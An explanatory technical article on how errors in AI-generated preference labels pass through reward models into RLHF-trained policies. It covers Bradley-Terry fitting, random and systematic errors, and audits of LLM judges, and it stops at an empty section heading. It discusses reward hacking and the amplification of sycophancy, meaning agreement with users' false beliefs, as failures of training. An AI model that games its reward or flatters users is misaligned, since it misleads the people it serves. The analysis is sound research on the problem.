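# Training reward models on AI-generated labels: how label errors spread and how expert labels correct them

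## How a reward model learns from another model's labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outputs or behaviours. It learns its scoring rule from examples with labels such as "good", "bad" or "better than the other one". Developers use reward models when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a program to measure it, as with how helpful an answer is or how neatly a shirt is folded. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second system, the policy, which learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

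At first, people supplied the labels. Because human labelling is slow and expensive, developers now often use another pretrained model instead, whose labels (AI labels) cost far less. Some AI labels are wrong, and the data doesn't show which ones.

Some tasks, such as mathematics and code, need no reward model because a program can check the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning was limited to prompts of this kind, partly to avoid the noise of a learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that such checks capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style, so developers still need a person or a model to judge these.

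### From outputs to a trained policy

A language model that has already learned to follow instructions first writes two or more responses to each of many prompts. A labeller, either a person or a pretrained model, then marks the responses, often by choosing the better of two. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and various language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The second answer was preferred. A prompt with two outputs and a label like this is called a preference pair. The format became standard because comparing two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one.

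Next the developer fits the reward model to the labels. The usual starting point is a pretrained language model with its last layer, the one that predicts words, replaced by a layer that outputs a single number. Finally the policy generates fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

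where x is a prompt, y an output that the policy produces for it, and r(x, y) the score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; here it compares the policy with π_ref, the policy as it stood before this step, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Without it the policy can drift towards outputs that earn high scores and are not good, a failure known as reward hacking.

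Labelling has usually finished by this last step, so the labeller's mistakes reach the policy only through the reward model's scores. The reward model now scores outputs that the labeller never labelled.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models that learn from preference pairs rest on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers output A to output B depend only on the reward gap, the difference between their two scores:

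P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive gap into a probability near one. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

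Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Training widens the gap; at a gap of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the labeller had marked the Zuma answer as better, the loss at the original scores would be −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training would push the gap the other way. The push would also be stronger, because the loss has a steeper slope for a label to which the model gave a lower probability. The slope with respect to the gap is 0.31 in size under the correct label and 0.69 under the reversed one.

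The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit this pair exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. It also treats labelling as a matter of chance, so some disagreement on close pairs is expected even from a labeller that behaves just as the model assumes. If the true gap were 0.8, for example, 31 labels in 100 would favour the weaker answer.

Instead of simply choosing A or B, a labeller can give a soft label, the probability p that A is better. The loss becomes −p log σ(gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−gap), which is lowest when the gap equals log(p / (1 − p)). The best gap is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. If the labeller simply chooses A, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without limit.

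### Recognition models and LLM judges

Most AI labels come from two kinds of pretrained model, recognition models and LLM judges. A recognition model detects what an input contains or shows. For example, a toxicity classifier flags abusive text, an object detector finds a cup in a picture, and a success detector determines whether a robot completed its task. A recognition model typically outputs a category and a confidence, and the developer picks a threshold that turns the confidence into a yes or a no. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade an output or choose the better of two. The developer can change a judge's criterion by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, whereas a recognition model detects whatever it was trained to detect, which may only roughly match what the developer wants. Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text,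 can fill either role.

The terminology in this area is not settled. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes LLM judges, which are off-the-shelf models without task-specific training; scalar reward models, which output a number; and generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a correct preference can come with an unreliable rationale, so the written judgment is a limited safeguard.

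An AI judge can give an output a yes-or-no label, grade it on a scale, or state a preference between two outputs. For yes-or-no labels, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) includes a prompt that has the language model DeepSeek-V3 label a response to a harmful request 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. A reward model can learn from such labels one output at a time, with the logistic function applied to the output's score instead of the gap between two scores. Developers also convert one form of label into another, most often by grading two outputs and treating the one with the higher grade as preferred. This discards the size of the difference between the grades unless developers keep it.

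A developer with a good judge does not strictly need a reward model, because the judge can score the policy's outputs directly during reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3 this way to give feedback on open-ended questions, with a vote over several of its judgments to make the feedback more reliable. This requires running the large model for every output that needs a score, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A separate reward model adds another source of error, because it has to generalise from the labelled outputs to new ones. But it is trained on a fixed set of labels that an expert can inspect and correct before training begins, and most methods of expert correction depend on that.

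Reusing an existing reward model can also pass the errors in its training labels, whoever made them, to new projects. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the developers gathered no new labels and used an existing open Bradley-Terry reward model to generate all the rewards in one training stage. They kept instruction-following prompts out of that stage because the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints.

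### Weak supervision and its route into reward learning

Learning from cheap, partly wrong labels is older than reward modelling for language models. Its general name is weak supervision, which *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) defines as a family of techniques for learning from data with noisier or less precise labels than usual. In the programmatic version that Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, review, users write small programs that each label part of the data. A program may apply a rule of thumb, look up a database or run a pretrained model from a related task. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from rules such as "spam if the email contains a URL". Each rule is poor by itself, and the method relies on combining many of them. (Writers on AI safety also use the phrase in another sense, for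 the supervision that people can offer a system whose knowledge exceeds their own, as in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025).)

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues propose applying the idea to rewards. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. The real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the developer uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. One remedy they list is distant supervision, in which people provide information about the robot's decisions in the aggregate, or "noisy hints about the correct evaluations", instead of properly evaluating a small fraction of those decisions. They cite systems in which users wrote rules that each generated many weak labels, but warn that agents are a harder case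 because an agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from. They also suggest combining frequent calls to an imperfect proxy with a few calls to the true objective, perhaps letting the agent request evaluations where it would learn the most from them. The paper presents this as a research direction, with suggested experiments but no results.

Six years later, a language model could apply the rules itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They showed a pretrained language model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and asked which response the principle favoured. They used the probabilities the model gave the two options as a soft label. They then trained a single reward model on 182,831 such comparisons and 135,296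 human comparisons about helpfulness.

In the researchers' runs, soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were almost 0 or 1, and the trained policies gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped those probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this limited the reward gap implied by any single label to 0.41, however confident the labelling model had been.

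By 2025, developers were using AI-generated labels to train a leading model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a helpfulness reward model for its reasoning model from 66,000 preference pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3. The developers queried the judge four times per pair, shuffled which response came first, averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to reward length. These steps deal with errors that vary between queries or result from position and length. They do little about a mistake that the judge repeats confidently in all four verdicts, because such a pair easily passes the filter. The developers used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage,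 because they found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

### What makes a label wrong

A random error is a wrong label that, given the correct label, is equally likely whatever the example's content. If the software that reads a judge's verdicts swapped A and B one time in fifty, regardless of what the responses were about, those errors would be random. A systematic error recurs on examples that share some feature. A judge whose training text ended while Zuma was in office would probably reverse the PRISM pair above, and would tend to make the same mistake on other questions about offices whose holders have since changed. These questions are hard cases for that judge, meaning that its labels on them are especially likely to be wrong. Random errors mostly blur the scores, but a reward model can learn a systematic error as if it were part of the task. *Language Models in the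 Loop* cautions that rule-based labellers may err more systematically than human annotators.

Errors also differ in direction. A false positive is a bad output with a good label, and a false negative is a good output with a bad one. The safety prompt in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* includes a reminder that a polite response containing harmful information is unsafe and that a curt refusal is safe. A judge that graded tone instead of content would produce a false positive on the polite response and a false negative on the refusal. If the cleaning robot is graded on visible dirt, a mess hidden under the rug is a false positive. In a preference pair, the two errors occur together, because a reversed label favours the worse output over the better one.

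All of these definitions depend on a reference label, the label that the person counting errors treats as correct, and reference labels can change. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers had picked the more harmless response, which was often the more evasive one. For the comparison tests in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer, between equally harmless responses, the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. For the same pair of responses, a label in favour of "I can't answer that" could be correct under the old instruction and an error under the new one.

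Reference labels usually come from people or experts, and Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons to rely on them. First, annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then the designers can overrule them freely. Second, they may provide evidence about some fact, in which case expertise matters and agreement among annotators is a good sign, but any of them can be mistaken. Third, they may have the authority, as representatives of the people the system affects, to decide how it should behave. No fact can then prove their labels wrong, and their disagreement is not noise, so Coyne considers it inappropriate to test these labels against designers' "gold" labels. He says the same of labels used as evidence of what a community prefers, and for these he recommends keeping the proportions of the vote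 instead of a single winner.

The distinction between facts and preferences also applies to expert corrections. A pharmacologist who overrules an LLM judge on whether an answer gives a safe dose offers evidence that the judge lacked, and other pharmacologists can check it. But the pharmacologist's label is no better a reference than a patient's for whether the answer should be blunt or gentle.

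## Mathematical analysis of how label errors reach the reward and the policy

The Bradley-Terry model infers reward gaps from label frequencies, so label errors that change the frequencies also change the gaps. If a share q of the labels on a pair mark output A as better, q acts as a soft label, and the training loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds the other output's by log(q / (1 − q)). The harm from an error depends on how it changes q and whether it does so in the same direction across many similar pairs.

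### Random flips

Suppose that a correct labeller would prefer A with probability p, and that a fault then reverses each label with probability e, whatever the outputs contain. A label ends up favouring A if it favoured A and survived, or if it favoured B and the fault reversed it:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2). When e is below one half, q lies on the same side of one half as p, so the fitted gap keeps its sign but moves closer to zero. At e = 1/2 the labels are random, and above one half the reward model learns the reverse order.

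With a true gap of 2 and e = 0.2, p = σ(2) = 0.881, q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.728, and the fitted gap is log(0.728 / 0.272), or about 0.99, which is half the true gap. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. A very small gap keeps a fraction 1 − 2e of its size, here 60%, whereas a true gap of 5 falls to 1.36. No fitted gap can exceed log 4 = 1.39, because label errors make even a perfect output lose a fifth of its comparisons.

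*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that training on noisy labels is equivalent to training on clean data with the wrong weights. Each label's weight is the probability that the noisy labeller gives it, divided by the probability that the correct labeller does. If the correct labeller prefers the better response with probability p = 0.99 and labels are flipped at a rate of e = 0.2, the wrong label appears with probability 0.206 instead of 0.01, so it gets about 20 times its correct weight. If p = 0.6, it gets only 1.1 times its correct weight. Random flips therefore distort the loss most on pairs with an obvious answer.

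Flips also raise the number of labels needed. On a close pair, the signal, q − 1/2, shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e while the sampling noise hardly changes, so reaching the same certainty takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for losses that train a policy directly on preference pairs. It assumes that prompts fall into two well-separated clusters with opposite correct answers. As long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) with N examples, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays under a bound that does not depend on the flip rate. Looser clusters widen the margin, so flips do the most harm where good and bad outputs are hard to tell apart.

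Some disagreement is not error in this sense, because the Bradley-Terry model itself draws labels at random. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn this way differed from the noiseless ones. The results still followed the square-root-logarithmic trend predicted by the paper's theory, with a slightly looser fit, although the theorem guarantees that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

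This analysis also covers a judge that errs more often when the better response is in one position, provided the developer shuffles the order. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time when the first response is better and 30% when the second is, random order gives each pair the average flip rate of 20%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states a general version of this equivalence. The paper's own example of unequal rates, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality, fits less well, because a reward model may be able to recognise GPT-4's style and learn the favouritism.

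### One score for many pairs

The figure of 0.99 holds for one pair fitted alone. A reward model gives each response a single number, so its gaps must add up, but shrunken gaps fitted separately generally do not. Three responses with true rewards 4, 2 and 0 have gaps of 2, 2 and 4. With e = 0.2, the best separate fits are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, but two gaps of 0.99 imply a third of 1.97. If the labeller compares all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when the gaps are 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58.

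The order survives here, as it always does when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. The fitted scores then rank responses by their total share of wins, and random flips pull all those shares towards one half by the same factor. Uneven comparisons can break the order. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards 4, 3.8, 1.9 and 0, and the labeller compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Clean labels would recover the true order. With random flips, the gap between A and D shrinks from 4 to 1.32, while the gaps between B and C and between C and D shrink from 1.9 to 0.95 each, which puts B 1.91 above D. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, even though every error was random and no label was more likely to be wrong than right.

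Preference data for language models look more like the uneven case. A prompt usually comes with a few responses, and the reward model compares nearly all outputs indirectly, through features it has learned they share. A corrected loss can undo the shrinkage if the developer knows e.

### Systematic errors become part of the reward

Now let the labeller respond to something besides quality. Let f(y) be a measurable feature of output y, such as its length, and let b be the weight that the labeller wrongly gives it. The labeller adds b times the difference in the feature to the true gap:

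P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b[f(A) − f(B)]) = σ([r(A) + b f(A)] − [r(B) + b f(B)])

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with reward r + b f, and the labels are consistent with that reward. As data accumulate, a reward model flexible enough to represent r + b f will converge to it, apart from a constant for each prompt that cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between two outputs' features. The weight on length then converges to the correct weight plus b.

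Suppose b is 0.3 per 100 words, and a concise answer is truly better by 0.5 but 300 words shorter. The labeller acts on a gap of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and picks the longer answer 60% of the time. The standard error of that share is 5 percentage points with 100 labels on such pairs and half a point with 10,000. More labels from this labeller therefore make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

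A panel of labellers helps only where their biases differ. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models each annotator as having a separate bias towards outputs with some attribute. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the votes determine each annotator's bias relative to the others, but not the average bias. Raising everyone's bias by c while lowering the attribute's true reward by c leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so no number of votes can distinguish a shared bias towards long answers from a real advantage of long answers. Comparing answers of equal length avoids the length bias but doesn't show how much length is worth. *BA-DPO* concludes that someone has to decide this on normative grounds. If the dispute is about a fact, a reference label from outside the panel can settle it.

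*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the fitted reward can shift even when the judge is calibrated, meaning, for example, that people prefer A in 70% of the pairs where the judge gives A a 70% chance. Suppose A is longer in half of those pairs, and people prefer it only 60% of the time, while A is shorter in the other half, and people prefer it 80% of the time. The judge is calibrated on average but still overrates length. The shift in the fitted reward depends on the average product of the judge's error and the difference in the feature between the two responses, and calibration doesn't make that average zero. Even if the average is zero on a reference sample, it may not be zero on the pairs a developer picks for labelling, because those pairs may contain more of one kind of error than the other.

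### Error rates that vary by example

A bias towards length can also be written as a flip rate that changes from pair to pair. It has the same effect as reversing 90% of the labels on the concise answer above and none on pairs of equal length. Research on classification calls this instance-dependent noise. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) contrasts it with noise that depends only on the correct class. With K classes, the simpler kind needs K² constants, the probabilities of labelling class i as class j. Instance-dependent noise replaces each constant with a function of the whole input, which for images may have 10,000 to a million dimensions.

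The labels alone cannot determine these functions. For a single pair the equation is still q = e + (1 − 2e)p, but e is now specific to that pair, so there are two unknowns and only one observed number, q. Suppose that 70% of a very large set of labels for the pair favours A. The equation holds if the labeller makes no mistakes and p is 0.7, if it reverses a quarter of its verdicts and p is 0.9, or if it reverses three quarters of them and p is 0.1, in which case A is clearly worse.

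*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) states that, in general, the error rates are unidentifiable without some constraint. Methods for this kind of noise therefore use additional information. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several of the assumptions in use, including that error rates stay under a known bound, that the noise on an input is a mixture of the noise on its parts, and that some outside information about the rates is available. A bound of one half would exclude the case in which A is worse, but it assumes that the labeller is right more often than not on every example, which is least safe in hard cases. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each input into a part that determines the correct label and a part that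 contributes to the mistakes. Its theorem identifies the error rates only if one can recover the part behind the mistakes, so the difficulty becomes recovering that part.

Several labels per example can supply the missing equations. According to a theorem in *InstanT* (2023), three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an example's error rates. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With two classes, there are three unknowns, the probability that the correct label is "good" and the error rate in each direction. Two exchangeable labels give only two free frequencies (how often both are "good" and how often exactly one is), while three labels give three. However, the result requires the labels to be independent given the correct label. Repeated queries to one LLM judge fail this condition if the judge misunderstands the question.

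### How the policy amplifies an unearned reward

The policy's objective, E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), has an exact solution. (Many papers write β for the penalty weight τ.) For each prompt, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π* itself. Dividing its probabilities for two outputs removes Z(x):

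π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

An error of Δ in the gap therefore multiplies the odds by exp(Δ / τ). If label errors raise A's reward by 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If A started with a 1% chance against a single alternative with 99%, the error alone would raise A's chance to 60%. With τ = 0.5, the factor is 2.7 and A's chance would rise only to 2.7%.

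The same algebra gives the loss caused by a wrong reward, which Du and colleagues write as τ times the KL divergence from the policy that the wrong reward induces to the policy that the right one would have induced. For a small error, this loss is approximately the variance of the error across the policy's outputs, divided by 2τ. An error that adds the same amount to every output's reward causes no loss, and one confined to outputs that the policy almost never produces causes very little. Overall accuracy on preference pairs may not reflect these differences.

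Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators with a built-in preference for certain names and had them vote on pairs of responses that ended in signatures. The average bias was about 1.0 on the log-odds scale, so an annotator with that bias would choose the favoured name in about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model but has the same optimum as training with one. The policy initially used the names equally often, but after training it used the favoured one with probability 0.96, a stronger bias than the average annotator's.

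Most label errors affect more than one output, so it is more useful to study how often a kind of behaviour appears after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for any behaviour that can be scored as g(y). At the optimum, the average of g changes by Cov(g, exp(r / τ)) / Z, with the covariance taken over the reference policy's outputs. The paper applies this to sycophancy, defined here as agreement with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. The change is also proportional to the product of the two groups' initial shares, so it is small if the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs.

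Strong optimisation can make a fault very common even when the reward model penalises it in most cases and on average, if a few faulty responses earn very high rewards. Suppose half of a policy's responses correct the user and earn a reward of 1, and the other half agree with the user. Of those that agree, 90% earn 0.5 and 10% earn 1.5, for an average of 0.6. With τ = 1, agreement falls from 50% to about 42%. With stronger optimisation, at τ = 0.1, it rises to about 94%, nearly all of it from the responses that earn 1.5.

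Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses back to the labels. They take the log-odds with which labellers favour an agreeing response over a correcting one and average it over such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly, agreement earns a higher mean reward if and only if this average is positive. The average can be negative even when labellers favour agreement on most pairs. If they favour it with probability 0.55 on nine pairs in ten and 0.05 on the tenth, for example, the average is slightly negative. If the model fits only approximately, agreement is still guaranteed a higher mean reward when the average exceeds a bound proportional to the average misfit.

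The researchers tested the predicted direction by using public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts. Agreement had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a policy write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. A model had written the agreeing and correcting responses on instruction, so the 30 to 40% figure may not hold for a policy's own outputs, but the direction of change did. Shapira and colleagues take the analysis as some support for supervision by rules or models, which would not inherit annotators' biases. The mathematics does not support this preference, since an LLM judge that favours agreement produces the same positive statistic.

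### Rank preservation

A learned reward can have the wrong values and still improve the policy if it ranks outputs correctly. Nishimori and colleagues call a learned reward rank-preserving if it puts one output above another whenever the true reward does. They prove that the optimal policy under any such reward has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy gives every output some probability and that not all outputs are equally good. This follows from the covariance formula. When g is the true reward, the change in its expected value is the covariance between the true reward and exp(r / τ), which is positive because both put outputs in the same order.

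The shrinkage from random flips is often tolerable because the developer can compensate by lowering τ. If every reward gap shrinks to 60% of its size, the resulting policy is the same as the one a clean reward would produce with τ divided by 0.6. Choosing the best of N responses depends only on the order of their rewards, so this shrinkage does not affect it.

Nishimori and colleagues preserve the order under random flips by using symmetric losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. The expected loss under flips is (1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z), which equals (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK. Flips therefore only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same reward minimises it. However, these losses do not recover the sizes of the gaps. Their theorem on rank preservation is meant to cover a wider class that includes the ordinary logistic loss, but its proof sketch determines the sign of each pair's gap separately.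 This works only if one scalar reward can minimise the loss on all pairs at once. The sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + exp(z)), meets that requirement because multiplying the true reward by a large number brings the loss on every pair close to its minimum. The logistic loss with flipped labels does not always meet it. In the four-response example above, the learned reward would still rank B over A if the labeller added a small number of direct comparisons between all the other pairs.

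A systematic error breaks rank preservation wherever b times the feature difference outweighs an opposite true gap, as it did for the concise answer. The policy may still improve, because rank preservation is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. Under weak optimisation, the average true reward rises if Var(r) + b · Cov(r, f) is positive, with both terms taken over the reference policy's outputs. A bias toward longer answers therefore does not lower average quality at first if longer answers tend to be better. It lowers average quality from the start only if the covariance between length and quality is negative enough to make the sum negative. A developer who checks the average quality of outputs may thus see an improvement while a particular fault becomes more common.

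### The rater-state example

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace one possible error numerically through all the stages. They hypothesize that annotators under prolonged stress, for example after hours of disturbing material, come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in this condition, and the condition raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the rise is 0.03, which moves an even pair from 0.50 to 0.53. Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same material may also make correlated errors. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the standard correction from survey statistics leaves the equivalent of about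 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

If the reward model fits the shifted frequency exactly, the gap rises by log(0.53 / 0.47) − log(0.50 / 0.50), or about 0.12. This multiplies the policy's odds of the validating response by exp(0.12 / τ). At τ = 0.1, changing three labels in a hundred therefore multiplies the odds by 3.3. The same three-point shift has a larger effect on a pair that starts at 0.90, where it adds 0.39 to the gap and multiplies the odds by about 49 at the same τ.

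The paper presents this as a hypothesis. Its values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, and its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and little of it from preference ranking. The arithmetic is more worrying for AI labels, though, because one judge often labels the whole dataset, so f equals 1. A judge with the same δ of 0.15 would move an even pair from 0.5 to 0.65, and at τ = 0.1 the odds would grow by a factor of about 490.

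### Assumptions that fail in practice

These factors are exact for an idealised procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, valuable mainly because it yields a simple loss. The approximation is especially rough for an LLM judge that always returns the same verdict on the same pair. If the judge picks whichever output has the higher r + b f, every label frequency is 0 or 1, and no finite reward gap minimises the loss. The reward model still learns the order of r + b f, but the size of the unearned reward depends on when training stops and on how the reward model shares its parameters between examples. Calculating exp(Δ / τ) then requires measuring Δ, because it can't be derived from the judge's bias alone.

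The assumption that error rates don't depend on content is also unrealistic. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that labellers confuse similar responses more often than distinct ones, which their analysis does not cover. Reversing the order of two nearly equal responses does little harm. The greater danger is a cluster of examples that the labeller usually gets wrong.

The theorems on rank preservation also assume that every pair of possible outputs has some chance of appearing in the labelled data. This is impossible in practice for text, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and training steadily moves the policy's outputs away from the labelled ones. The reward model's errors on those outputs need not resemble b f, or anything else that an audit of the labels would find.

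Finally, reinforcement learning seldom reaches the optimum. It can reinforce only the outputs that the policy produces, so an output that starts with a probability of one in a billion may never be sampled and receive its undeserved reward. But an error in how the reward model scores length can affect the policy from the first step, because almost every batch contains longer and shorter answers. Stopping early limits how far the policy follows such an error. DeepSeek's late use of its preference reward limits exploitation in the same way, by giving the policy less time to exploit the reward model's errors, although it does not correct them.

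## Comparisons of AI labels with human labels in language and mathematics

Researchers have studied the errors in real AI labels by auditing the labels and by comparing models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded responses from many language models, it flags 5,957 of 97,816 examples, or 6.09%. The estimate is 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labeled by both people and a language model. For the three datasets with only human labels, the estimates are 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. At face value, AI labels look much more accurate than most human labels.

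The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels a classifier's predictions suggest are wrong. Its method, confident learning, splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. An example is suspect if the classifier's probability for a different label is at least as high as its average probability for that label among examples that have it. The estimated noise ratio is the number of flagged examples divided by the total. The paper does not report that people checked the flagged examples.

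The ratio therefore measures how hard the labels are to predict from the content, not how often people would disagree with them, so it can be low even when the labels have a large systematic error. For example, if GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers, the classifier would learn to predict high grades for long answers. It would then flag the few long answers with low grades, even though those grades might be correct.

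Human labels can also look noisy when they are sound. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred, but the paper trains its models to score one response at a time. If the preferred response is labeled good and the other bad, the better of two poor answers gets a good label and the worse of two excellent answers gets a bad one. No classifier given only one response could predict such labels well, which probably explains part of the very high ratios.

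The paper uses the low ratios to justify treating HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable references in experiments that add artificial errors. This is reasonable for random errors. But UltraFeedback's 6% figure doesn't show how often GPT-4's grades differ from an expert's, and measuring that requires reference labels.

### How often LLM judges agree with reference labels

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. One of its benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers that human experts also judged. Excluding comparisons the experts called a tie, the models agreed with the experts on 79% to 85%.

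The researchers also report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts independently, at their usual rates. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench the judges' κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, and Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates a judge's ability.

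Chance probably explains only part of this gap. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so the 84.9% agreement of the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would give a κ of 0.70. The paper reports a κ of 0.51, probably because κ includes the ties that the agreement figure omits, and judges and people often disagree about what counts as a tie. Disagreement about ties matters less than reversed verdicts for training on preference pairs, because a tie implies a small reward gap.

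MT-Bench also can't distinguish strong judges very well. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, found that people agreed with one another on a little over 80% of comparisons, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with people. A judge that disagrees with one expert on 15% of pairs may therefore be at least as good a labeller as a second expert.

The judges' scores differ much more on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on 96.4% of them and the small model Qwen 3 8B on 64.5%, while guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, down from 83.2% on MT-Bench. A developer who chose GPT-4o because it agrees with people about chatbot answers could therefore get wrong labels on a third of the pairs that should be judged on correctness.

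### Position, length and self-preference

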